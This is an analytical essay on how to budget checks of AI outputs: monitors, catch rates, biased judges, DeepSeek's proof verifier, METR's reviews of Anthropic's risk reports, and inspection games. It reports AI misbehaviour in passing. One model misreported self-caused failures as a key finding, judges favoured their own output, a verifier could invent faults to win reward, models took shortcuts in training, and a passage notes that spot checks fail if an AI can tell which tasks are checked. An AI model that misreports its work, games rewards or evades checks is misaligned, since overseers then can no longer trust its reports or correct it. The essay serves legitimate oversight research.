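Agents can sometimes repair their own mistakes, which is also a reason not to interrupt them over every one. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a monitor to step in only when intervening is expected to improve the final result, taking into account whether the agent could recover alone. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) varies the interval between reviews during the task. A reviewer checks the work on a schedule or when the agent requests it, and if a review raises doubts but the reviewer lets the agent continue,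 the next review comes sooner. Scheduled reviews are useful because an agent may not detect that it is stuck.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) gives some evidence that intervening during a run can help. It describes monitoring a coding agent on tasks where the agent had previously got stuck in loops or departed from its plan. Returning the agent to an earlier point with a message about the problem shortened its runs and raised the share of tasks it solved. The benefit across all tasks would be smaller, since the agent was already known to have problems with these.

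Simple rules that need no model calls use so little compute that an agent can run them after every step and run checks that use more compute less often. In a small pilot study, *VReAct* (2026), such rules accounted for eight of nine corrections.

An action that the agent can't undo, such as sending a payment, needs a check beforehand rather than at the next interval, even if the last check was recent, because redoing the block wouldn't bring the money back. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, proposes automatically finding the dangerous parts of a long plan, such as logins, file deletions and financial transactions, and verifying only those. This would keep the amount of checking manageable when a plan has hundreds of steps, but any dangerous step that the search missed would go ahead unchecked.

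## How much to spend on checking the checkers

The best number and placement of checks depend on the checker's catch rate and false-rejection rate, which operators usually have to estimate. They can measure these rates by running the checker on outputs that people have already labelled right or wrong. They can also review the checker's verdicts and overturn the mistaken ones. Measuring the rates takes a fixed amount of work but changes no verdicts, whereas review takes more work for each verdict it covers but directly changes which outputs get through.

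### What it costs to measure a catch rate

Suppose the software team runs its automated reviewer on 100 changes known to be wrong, and the reviewer rejects 80 of them. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of

√(d(1 − d)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04

or four percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. With the example's other values, missed errors would then cost between $27 and $58 per change. Halving the standard error takes 400 known errors.

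Most of the expense is in finding the errors. If 20% of changes are wrong, the team has to label about 500 random changes to find 100 wrong ones. At 15 minutes of an engineer's time per change, that costs $15,000. (The team can also use the 400 correct changes to estimate r, with a standard error of 1.5 points.) If only 1% of changes were wrong, the team would have to label 10,000, at a cost of $300,000.

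The study costs the same no matter how many changes the reviewer later checks, so its share of spending falls as the number of changes grows. But the team has to repeat it after each upgrade, because a new producer makes different errors and a new checker misses different ones. The table adds the study's $15,000 cost to the $30 the team already spends producing and checking each change.

| Changes per year | Measurement share, one study a year | Measurement share, six studies a year |
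|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 23% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 3% |

The labels can be wrong as well. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and the engineers notice 90% of the errors it catches but only 60% of those it misses, they will estimate its catch rate at 86%. Labelling more changes in the same way won't reduce this bias.

### How precise the measurement has to be

A measurement only has to be precise enough to settle a decision. Suppose the team is deciding whether to have an engineer read every change the automated reviewer accepts, at roughly $30 per change. The engineer would catch 80% of the remaining errors and never reject a correct change. The team thinks there is a 75% chance that the reviewer's catch rate is 90% and a 25% chance that it is 50%.

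If the team doesn't know the catch rate, paying for the engineer is slightly better. Missed errors and the engineer's time cost $38 per change, compared with $40 for missed errors without the engineer. If the team knew the catch rate, it would use the engineer only when the rate was 50%, and the average cost would fall to $27.50, so knowing the rate is worth $10.50 per change.

The team can tell a 90% catch rate from a 50% one with 20 known errors rather than 100. If it sets the cut-off at 15 catches, it will draw the wrong conclusion about 1% of the time when the true rate is 90% and 2% of the time when it is 50%. Finding 20 errors means labelling about 100 changes for $3,000, and the study pays for itself after about 300 changes.

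Epoch AI tested models on its own work before deciding what to automate. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work, so people still had to find and fix the mistakes. But Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

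### Planted errors

An operator can avoid most of the labelling by planting errors. The operator takes outputs known to be correct, puts a mistake in each, mixes them with ordinary work and counts how many of the altered outputs the checker rejects. Programmers automate this in mutation testing, where a tool slightly alters a program, such as by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", to see whether the test suite fails. Airports test their security screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens.

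Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker could catch every altered "less than" sign and still miss a mistake like that. If the team's reviewer catches 95% of planted errors but 80% of natural ones, the team will estimate that missed errors cost $10 per change when they cost $40.

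Planting real errors that users reported earlier makes the test more realistic, although it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Another method compares two checkers. Suppose checker A finds 40 errors in a batch and checker B finds 30, with 24 in common. A caught 24 of B's 30 errors, which suggests that A catches 80% of all errors and that the batch contains 50. This estimate assumes that the checkers miss errors independently. If the batch contains ten more errors that neither checker can detect, the total is 60 and A's true catch rate is 67%.

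Industrial researchers have studied human inspectors since the 1960s and found that they miss more defects when products are complicated or defects are rare. Planting many errors in a test makes errors common, so it can make people look better at checking than they are. This problem mainly affects people, because a language model that judges each output in a separate call has no information about how common errors are.

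False rejections distort results most when defects are rare. An inspector who catches 80% of defects and rejects 2% of good parts will reject 2.1% of all parts when only 0.1% are defective. Anyone who used the rejection rate to estimate the defect rate would overestimate it by a factor of about 20.

### Correcting a biased judge with a few labels

An operator who knows d and r can correct for this. The checker rejects a share q = pd + (1 − p)r of outputs, so the error rate is

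p = (q − r)/(d − r)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for screening tests. In the code example, a rejection rate of 24% gives an error rate of 20%. Suppose the rejection rate falls to 16% after the team upgrades its agent. The new error rate is 8.6% if d and r haven't changed. The error rate is 15% if d has fallen to 0.5 because the new agent's errors are harder to catch.

This correction works best when the operator already has good estimates of d and r. With estimates from 100 labelled errors and 400 labelled correct changes, the corrected error rate has a standard error of 2.1 points, even if the reviewer has judged an unlimited number of changes. If those 500 labelled changes are a random sample of the current changes, the share that are wrong estimates the error rate with a standard error of 1.8 points, so the correction makes the estimate less precise.

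A better method is to estimate the error rate separately among the changes that the judge accepted and those that it rejected, and then weight each estimate by the size of its group. (Prediction-powered inference extends this idea to judges that give scores.) The operator can save still more labels by choosing how many to take from each group. For the most precise estimate, each group's share of the labels should be proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the labels within it. The number of labels required, as a fraction of the number needed without a judge, is then

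(√((1 − d)(1 − r)) + √(dr))²

The table gives illustrative calculations of how many labels a judge saves when its verdicts cost nothing and are available for an unlimited number of outputs.

| Judge | Random labels, 20% of outputs wrong | Random labels, 2% wrong | Best split of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.50, r = 0.10 | 17% | 3% | 20% |
| d = 0.80, r = 0.10 | 43% | 10% | 50% |
| d = 0.95, r = 0.05 | 73% | 25% | 81% |

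Even if the judge in the running example were free, it could replace only half of the human labels. The best split takes 40% of the labels from rejected outputs, whether those make up 24% of all outputs or 11%. That split depends on values of p, d and r that the operator doesn't yet know, but rough guesses are enough to get most of the saving.

The correction should be separate for each producer, because a judge may be more lenient with some than with others. Language models can be lenient with their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) investigates whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. The paper defines self-preference as a model scoring its own outputs higher than other outputs that people consider equally good. The human comparison matters because a strong model's outputs may really be better.

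Epoch's later tests are harder to explain in that way. All six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. An operator who used such a model to decide whether it was ready to replace a person might replace the person too early.

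Even a small bias can decide a close comparison. Suppose two producers are each right 80% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs from both. If it also accepts 30% of its own model's wrong outputs but only 20% of the other's, its own model will appear two points better. More verdicts will make the operator more confident in this false result.

### Reviewing the verdicts themselves

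A checker can also be right about an output for the wrong reason. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran into this problem when training a model to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a verifier that lists the faults in a proof and then gives it a score s′ of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward in training was

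R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s is the mathematicians' score and R_format is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the listed faults are real. If the mathematicians gave a proof 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving it 0 and inventing a fault.

Invented faults do harm when a producer uses the verifier's list of faults to revise its proof. To discourage them, DeepSeek had mathematicians grade some of the verifier's analyses on whether the faults existed and justified the verifier's score. It then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. An analysis with the right score but only invented faults should earn little or nothing.

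The meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation. This is weaker evidence of improvement than a grade from an independent judge would be, because the verifier had just been trained to score well with the meta-verifier. The accuracy of the verifier's own scores stayed the same, so the experiment shows a benefit for anyone who acts on the verifier's explanations, but not for an operator who only wants to know whether to accept a proof.

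DeepSeek used the same idea to train the producer to assess its own proofs accurately. When the producer wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. In later training, 76% of the reward depended on the proof's score and 24% on the self-assessment. For a proof that scored zero, the producer could still earn up to 0.24 if it identified the flaws, but it earned nothing if it rated the proof perfect.

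### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the producer improved, its errors became harder for people to find, and labelling took longer. DeepSeek replaced the human labels with this procedure:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives m opinions on whether the fault is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
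3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a valid fault, the proof gets a score of 1. In all other cases, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but don't give a rate of agreement.

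A calculation shows why the verifier and the meta-verifier are both useful. Suppose one analysis by the verifier has a 10% chance of finding a subtle flaw in a flawed proof and a 5% chance of reporting a false flaw in a correct one. If the verifier writes 64 independent analyses, at least one will find the flaw 99.9% of the time, but at least one will also report a false flaw in 96% of correct proofs. Now suppose the meta-verifier confirms 90% of real flaws and 5% of false ones. If one confirmed flaw is enough to fail a proof, the procedure still catches 99.8% of flawed proofs and fails only 15% of correct ones. For a correct proof, an average of 3.2 of the 64 analyses report a flaw. If the meta-verifier checks each of these five times, it adds about 16 calls to the verifier's 64.

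Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that models learn to confirm faults from fewer examples. The earlier factoring example shows the same difference in difficulty.

### A search that spends nearly everything on checks

For the hardest competition problems, DeepSeek scaled up production and checking together, using one model for both. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses in all. In each round, it took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight analyses, giving priority to those that identified faults. It then wrote a revised proof for each pair. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds.

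Each round therefore produces 512 new proofs. If every new proof also gets 64 analyses, a search that runs for all 16 rounds produces 8,256 proofs and about 528,000 analyses. The checking share depends on the length of an analysis relative to a proof, which Shao and colleagues don't report. By the formula given earlier, the share is 98% if they are equally long and 86% if an analysis is a tenth as long. Both figures leave out the self-assessment that comes with each proof.

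Some of this checking may be unnecessary. A single reported fault means that a proof can't pass all 64 analyses. If each analysis has a 30% chance of finding a fault in a wrong proof, it will take 3.3 analyses on average to get the first report. But the search also uses average scores to decide which proofs to improve, so it can't always stop checking a proof at the first reported fault.

Requiring 64 passes also means that even a low rate of false rejections can eliminate many correct proofs. If each analysis has a 1% chance of wrongly faulting a correct proof, the proof has a 53% chance of passing all of them. At 5%, the chance is below 4%, so a checker that often reports nonexistent faults would be almost useless in this search.

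Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from a Chinese olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs for all the fully solved problems passed every analysis, and the model usually identified the real faults in the others. This is good evidence that the checks worked, but 20 correct proofs are a small sample. Even if no wrong proof passed, the true share of wrong proofs among those that pass could be as high as 14%.

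On another set of 91 problems, DeepSeek's model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro according to DeepSeek's own verifier. DeepSeek had trained its model to score well on that verifier, so this comparison is much less convincing than the mathematicians' grades.

### Where another layer stops paying

The meta-verifier can make mistakes too, and a third model could check its judgments. Another layer is worth adding only if the errors it removes justify the compute it uses, and it can remove errors only if its mistakes differ from those of the layers below.

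The code reviewer discussed earlier rejects 24 of every 100 changes. Eight of those rejections are mistakes, which cost $30 each. If a second model reviewed the rejections and reversed 90% of the mistaken ones, it would save an average of $216 per 100 changes. If it also reversed 1% of the 16 correct rejections, it would let through errors that cost $1,000 each, adding an average of $160. The net gain would be $56 per 100 changes, so the review would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $2.33 per rejection. If the model reversed 2% of the correct rejections, the added errors would cost $320, and the review would lose money even if it were free to run.

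The mistakes that remain after this layer cost $184 per 100 changes, or $7.67 per rejection. Even a perfect third layer that reviewed all the second model's decisions couldn't save more than this. When each layer removes most of the remaining loss, the most the next one can save falls quickly, so few layers are worth adding.

Acceptances are different because they usually list no faults to confirm, so reviewing one properly means searching the output for errors again. In DeepSeek's labelling procedure, the meta-verifier checks only the analyses that report faults. Of the 76 changes that the code reviewer accepts, four are wrong. A second reviewer with the same $20 price and 10% false-rejection rate would gain about $3.50 per accepted change if it caught half of those errors. If it caught only a quarter, because it tended to miss the same errors as the first, it would lose nearly $10 per change.

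The last layer of checking has to be something the operator accepts without a further check. For DeepSeek this was the mathematicians' judgement, and for a formal proof it can be a small, well-tested proof checker. When neither is available, the operator may have to wait for results in actual use, which is risky if a missed error can do serious harm.

### An outside check on a developer's own checks

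AI developers face this problem when they assess whether their own models are dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk from misaligned models and evaluates the company's automated monitoring. It also includes Claude's review of that assessment, though Claude may share blind spots with the models being assessed.

METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, provided an outside check in October with its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also led them to think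 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Doubts about a checker's catch rate matter even when everyone agrees with its verdict. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and an assessment clears 95% of safe models. If the assessment catches 90% of dangerous models, a model it clears has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If it catches only half, the chance is 5.5%. The catch rate was also the main point of disagreement in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

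The October review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it couldn't correct for evidence the report left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

For a separate assessment of how much AI speeds up AI research, METR got much more access, including extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check this judgement only to a limited extent. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,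 on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence behind them, but readers have to trust its interpretation of evidence that it says could often plausibly be read in several ways.

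## Whether the checking share should rise with the stakes

An operator should normally spend more compute on checks when a wrong output can do more damage. But higher stakes also justify spending more on production, so checks shouldn't necessarily take a larger share of the budget.

Let g be spending on production and v spending on checks, both per output. The error rate p(g) falls as production spending rises, and the fraction of errors that the checks miss, m(v), falls as checking spending rises. (In the earlier notation, m is 1 − d.) Leaving out false rejections, the expected cost of an output is

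g + v + L·p(g)·m(v)

How the best share changes with L depends on the shapes of p and m. The calculations below illustrate this with simple shapes and are not published findings.

### When the share stays constant

Suppose the error rate p is proportional to g^−a, where g is the compute used for production, and the miss rate m is proportional to v^−b, where v is the compute used for checking. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, ten times as much production compute divides the error rate by about three, and ten times as much checking compute divides the miss rate by ten.

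Write X for the expected loss that remains, L·p·m. Setting the derivatives of the cost to zero gives g = aX and v = bX, so the checking share is

v/(g + v) = b/(a + b)

The checking share comes to 67% in the example, whatever the stakes, because higher stakes make production and checking spending more valuable by the same factor. A 1% increase in production spending always removes about a% of the remaining loss, and a 1% increase in checking spending always removes about b%.

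Total spending does rise, in proportion to L^(1/(1 + a + b)). In the example, stakes ten times as high justify spending 2.5 times as much on both production and checks, which together cut the rate of undetected errors to a quarter. If b were 0.25 instead of 1, the checking share would be 33% at any stakes.

These curves can't hold at very low spending, since neither p nor m can exceed 1. When little is at stake, it may be best not to check at all.

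### When only the checks can improve

An operator who already uses the best available model may have no practical way to reduce p. Suppose also that each extra unit of checking removes the same fraction of the errors still left, so that m = e^(−kv). The best amount of checking is then

v = ln(kLp)/k

or zero if kLp is below 1. This is the continuous version of the repeated-check example, where the number of worthwhile checks grew with the logarithm of the stakes.

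Because production spending stays fixed, checking's share of spending has to rise with the stakes. If producing one output costs 1 unit, p = 0.1 and k = 1, checking becomes worth its cost when L passes 10. Its share reaches 62% at L = 50, 80% at L = 500 and 89% at L = 50,000. The share also rises if extra production spending cuts errors exponentially but at a slower rate than checking, because each extra unit then cuts errors more when spent on checks.

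In the curves that Singhi and colleagues fitted to mathematics problems, the checking share rose with the budget, which is closer to this pattern than to a constant share. But their experiments covered a limited range of budgets, and the model assumes that enough checking can catch every error.

### When the checker can't see some errors

Some errors stay invisible to a checker no matter how often it looks, as when tests follow a mistaken specification. Suppose that the checks can never catch 2% of errors, and that extra production spending x can reduce the error rate:

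- p = 0.1 × e^(−0.5x)
- m = 0.02 + 0.98 × e^(−v)

Production costs one unit plus x. The best plan at each level of stakes is:

| L | Production spending | Checking spending | Checking share | Outputs with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 61% | 2.2% |
| 500 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 5,000 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 41% | 0.04% |
| 50,000 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 28% | 0.004% |

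If an output costs $10 to produce, as in the code example, these stakes run from $100 to $500,000.

Up to L = 500, all the extra money goes to checks because they remove errors twice as fast as production does. By then, half of the errors that get through are invisible to checks. More checking can reduce only the other half, while better production reduces both halves, so beyond L = 500 checking spending stays at 3.9 units and every further unit goes to production.

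The share falls only because production can improve. If it couldn't, the operator would keep adding checks, and the checking share would be 89% at L = 50,000. But the invisible errors would still cause a loss of 100 units per output, and an operator whose outputs are worth less than that shouldn't use the system for this task.

Adding a different kind of check can be a better use of money than more production or more of the same check. At L = 50,000, spending two more units on the original check would remove only 0.9 units of expected loss. Suppose another check costs two units and catches 90% of errors, including 90% of those the first can't detect. Adding it has the same effect as dividing the stakes by ten, so the operator can spend 4.6 units less on production for the same expected loss. The total cost falls by 2.6 units, and the checking share rises from 28% to 51%. A falling share can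 therefore mean that an operator has run out of good checks, and a new kind of check may raise it again.

### When the producer responds to checks

So far we have assumed that the producer makes the same errors whether or not anyone checks its work. People who can gain by cutting corners may behave differently when they are checked, and so may models in training. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break a rule. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s.

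In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) analyzes ticket inspections on public transport. A passenger either pays the fare or travels without a ticket and risks a fine. If inspectors check nobody, nobody pays, but if everybody pays, inspections waste money. In the only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, both sides act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. The fraction of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the fraction who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a $3 fare, a $60 fine and checks that cost $1.50, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% don't pay.

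The same reasoning applies to a contractor who supplies AI-written code changes and can save money by not testing them. Let B be what the contractor gains by skipping the tests and F the penalty if the operator finds out. Suppose that every untested change is wrong, every tested one is right, and a check costs c and catches a fraction d of wrong changes. In equilibrium:

- the operator checks a fraction B/(d(B + F)) of changes
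- the contractor skips the tests on a fraction c/(dL)

If B is $50, F is $200, c is $20 and d is 0.8, the operator checks 25% of changes, whatever the size of its loss L. The contractor skips the tests on 2.5% of changes when L is $1,000 and on 0.25% when L is $10,000. When L rises, the operator is tempted to check more, and the contractor responds by cheating less until extra checks are no longer worthwhile.

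The ticket example hides this result because the fare is both the passenger's gain and the operator's loss. Avenhaus separates the two in a model of arms control. A state complies if inspectors are likely enough to catch a violation, and the required probability depends only on what the state would gain by cheating and lose if caught. In a version with false alarms, where some cheating remains, a larger loss to the inspector reduces cheating. Avenhaus also reports that inspectors who divide their effort among several areas should concentrate on those where cheating is most profitable, which may not be those where it does the most harm.

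Announcing the inspection rate can greatly reduce the operator's costs. In the contractor example, checks and missed errors cost the operator an expected $25 per change. If the operator could publicly commit to checking 26% of changes, the contractor would do best to test everything, and the expected cost would fall to $5.20. The commitment has to be credible, because once the contractor complies, the operator is tempted to save money by skipping the checks.

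If the operator wrongly rejects 10% of properly tested changes and penalises the contractor for those too, honesty becomes less attractive and the required checking rate rises from 25% to about 28%. If the penalty were below $12.50, even checking every change wouldn't deter cheating, because the checker misses a fifth of wrong changes.

The model's predictions were only partly right in Munich. Avenhaus found that the actual inspection rate was close to the predicted one, so fines should have roughly paid for the inspectors. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognised inspectors in time to avoid them, and that inspectors didn't allow enough for differences in how often and when people travel. Spot checks on an AI system would have a similar weakness if it could tell which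 tasks someone would check.

A deployed model doesn't usually change its behaviour from day to day in response to how often people check it. But checking can change behaviour during training, where the Qwen team found that a monitor's penalties nearly eliminated the shortcuts it could detect. The developer sets both the reward and the penalty during training, and can use fewer checks if the penalty is larger. The result would not carry over to a model with a lot to gain from a single undetected action. If the gain were 99 times the penalty, checks would have to catch more than 99% of such actions to deter them.

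When honest mistakes are common and harmful enough, the operator should check every output anyway, and needs no extra checking to deter cheating. The inspection game is most useful when honest mistakes alone don't justify checking everything.

### Uncertain and catastrophic losses

An operator who is unsure of L but cares only about average cost can plan as if L were known to equal its average, because the expected loss is proportional to L. This average is often much higher than the most likely value. If L is equally likely to be ten times the operator's best guess or a tenth of it, the average is about five times the guess.

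Underestimating L also leads to larger losses than overestimating it. In the model where only checks can improve, with k = 1, an operator who overestimates L by a factor of ten loses a net 1.4 units per output, while one who underestimates it by the same factor loses 6.7 units.

The average loss per error can be very hard to estimate when a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose one error in ten costs $1,000, one in 100 costs $10,000, one in 1,000 costs $100,000, and so on. Each size of loss adds $100 to the average, so the average is $300 if losses stop at $100,000 and $700 if they stop at $1 billion. A record of 100 past errors has an 89% chance of containing no loss of $100,000 or more, so it gives little evidence of where losses stop. An operator may also leave out losses that fall on other people.

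Risk aversion raises the effective stakes further. Economists often describe a company's attitude to risk by its risk tolerance, T, which is roughly the largest sum it would stake on an even chance of winning T or losing half of T. Under the usual exponential formula, a rare loss of L counts as much as

T(e^(L/T) − 1)

For a company with a risk tolerance of $1 million, a rare $100,000 loss counts as $105,000, a $1 million loss as $1.7 million and a $3 million loss as $19 million. The company should plan as if L had the higher value. This raises total spending but doesn't always raise the checking share. In the example with invisible errors, a risk-averse operator with L above 500 should spend a smaller share on checks than one who cares only about averages.

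An operator may not want to put a price on some losses, such as deaths or the end of the company. The operator can instead set a limit on the probability of an undetected error and look for the least expensive way to meet it. This leads to the same plans as pricing the loss. In the table above, the checking share is 80% for a limit of 0.4% and 28% for a limit of 0.004%, so the operator still needs to know how production and checks respond to spending.

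Very strict limits are also hard to demonstrate. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating a limit of one in a million takes about three million error-free outputs, and the test itself could cause the irreversible loss the operator wanted to prevent.

The operator can also spend money on reducing L, by keeping backups, delaying payments or releasing a change to a few users first. In the same example, a precaution that cut L from 50,000 to 500 would be worth up to 9.2 units per output, more than twice what the operator spends on checks. It would also raise the best checking share from 28% to 80%. Fewer of these precautions are available for an action that can't be undone, so more of the protection has to come from better production and checks made beforehand.

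### Verification effort in chip design

Some industries classify their work by the consequences of failure and record how much checking it gets. Chip design has unusually detailed figures because Siemens, which sells chip design and checking software, regularly commissions surveys from the Wilson Research Group.

The surveys cover two kinds of chip. An application-specific chip, or ASIC, has its circuits fixed in manufacturing, so correcting a serious mistake can require another production run, called a spin. Users can reprogram a field-programmable chip, or FPGA, after manufacture, so its mistakes are usually less expensive to fix.

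In all four surveys reported in *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020), ASIC projects spent a larger share of their time than FPGA projects on verification, meaning checks that the design works as intended. The average shares were 57% for ASICs and 46% for FPGAs in 2014, but the gap had narrowed by 2020, when they were 56% and 51%. We would expect this difference if the share rose with the stakes, though ASIC projects also had larger teams and may have had harder designs.

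The definition of checking matters more than the difference between the two kinds of chip. Foster also gives peak team sizes and how engineers divided their time. In 2020 the average ASIC project had 10.3 design engineers, who spent 47% of their time on verification, and 11.4 verification engineers, who spent 41% of theirs on debugging. These figures and the matching ones for FPGAs allow a rough calculation of the share in labour:

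| Measure | ASIC | FPGA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of project time, as reported | 56% | 51% |
| Share of engineers' time | 75% | 72% |
| Share of engineers' time, counting verification engineers' debugging as production | 53% | 50% |

The last two rows treat peak team sizes as if they lasted the whole project, so they probably overstate the number of engineers at work. Asking engineers directly wouldn't settle the matter. Siemens' *Part 3* (2022) points out that people are inclined to repeat the claim that verification takes 70% of the effort because so many articles make it, even though the figure has no credible source.

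Total spending can rise sharply while the share spent on checking barely changes. ASIC projects with more than 80 million logic gates had 3.5 times as many engineers at their peak as those with under a million, but verification engineers made up 52% of the team on the larger projects and 48% on the smaller ones. That looks much like the constant-share model, but it isn't a clean test, because a larger chip takes more work to design even if the cost of a mistake stays the same.

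How much verification a project gets seems to depend heavily on how likely errors are. Siemens' *Part 8*, another post on the 2022 survey, explains that projects with little verification tend to combine already verified designs, while those with a lot often contain much new design work. It also reports an average of about one verification engineer per designer, but says five per designer is not unusual for processors.

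More checking hasn't made first-attempt success common in chip design. From 2007 to 2020, the average number of verification engineers on an ASIC project grew 2.4 times, while the number of designers grew 1.3 times. Yet Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports that the share of projects whose first chips were good enough for production stayed at about 30–33% for years, despite large investments in tools and staff. The extra checking may still have been worthwhile, since it could have kept the success rate from falling as designs became more complicated.

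Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the first-time success rate has since fallen to 5% of ASIC respondents, from 14.4% in 2024. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 people and found that verification still takes roughly half of project time. A change in recruitment in 2024 makes comparisons with earlier surveys less reliable, and Foster doesn't attribute the fall to any single cause.

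The usual checks may be missing more errors than they used to. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail when hardware, software and power management interact, even though every part passed its tests and formal checks. If such failures are common, repeating the same checks will do little to catch them, and engineers need ways to test the whole system before they manufacture it.

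Among the surveyed FPGA projects that follow safety standards, the median share of time spent on functional safety was between 30% and 40%, according to Foster's companion report, *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*. That work includes analysis and paperwork as well as checks. Siemens' *Conclusion* compared missed bugs in safety-critical and other FPGA projects in the 2018 survey and found that a process adopted for safety "does not necessarily ensure quality". The safety-critical projects may have started with more errors, because safety features are themselves complicated.

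### Software levels in aviation

Aviation links checks to stakes more explicitly. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, has five levels based on the worst effect a failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how many of those need independence, which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines as verification by someone who didn't produce the item. It also determines how thoroughly tests must exercise the code:

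| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition that can change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

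Between levels C and A, the number of objectives rises by only 15%, but the number that require independence grows sixfold. The tests must also meet a stricter criterion at each higher level. At the highest stakes, the standard therefore mainly requires checks by different people and more searching tests, which is consistent with the model with invisible errors.

The table counts objectives, though, not effort. One objective may take an afternoon and another several months, and some concern planning and record-keeping rather than checking. AFuzion's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, from a consultancy that works on such projects, says that costs rise with the level because design, documentation and implementation become more rigorous, as do reviews and verification. Total spending therefore rises with the stakes, but we can't tell from this whether the checking share does.

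The rules also do not come from minimising expected cost. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. This helps explain why the standard prescribes how to develop and check software instead of setting an error rate to measure.

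### Materiality in auditing

Auditors of company accounts set their effort by materiality, the size of error that could influence someone who relies on the accounts. In one common method, the auditor samples individual dollars from the recorded total and examines the transactions they belong to. If the auditor expects to find no errors, the sample size follows from the 3/p rule, which for any accepted risk becomes approximately

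(V/E) × ln(1/β)

where V is the recorded total, E is the largest error the auditor can tolerate and β is the accepted risk of missing an error of that size.

For $10 million of customer debts, a tolerable error of $500,000 and a 5% risk, the auditor needs to check 60 items. Cutting the risk tenfold, to 0.5%, raises that to 106, while cutting the tolerable error tenfold, to $50,000, raises it to 600. Increasing confidence therefore takes far fewer extra checks than finding smaller errors.

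Auditors usually set materiality in relation to a company's size, for example as a percentage of its profit. If the company and the tolerable error are both ten times as large, the formula still gives a sample of 60 items, even though a material error could cost investors far more. Audits of large companies do take longer, because there are more kinds of transactions and more locations to examine, but audit fees usually grow more slowly than a company's assets.

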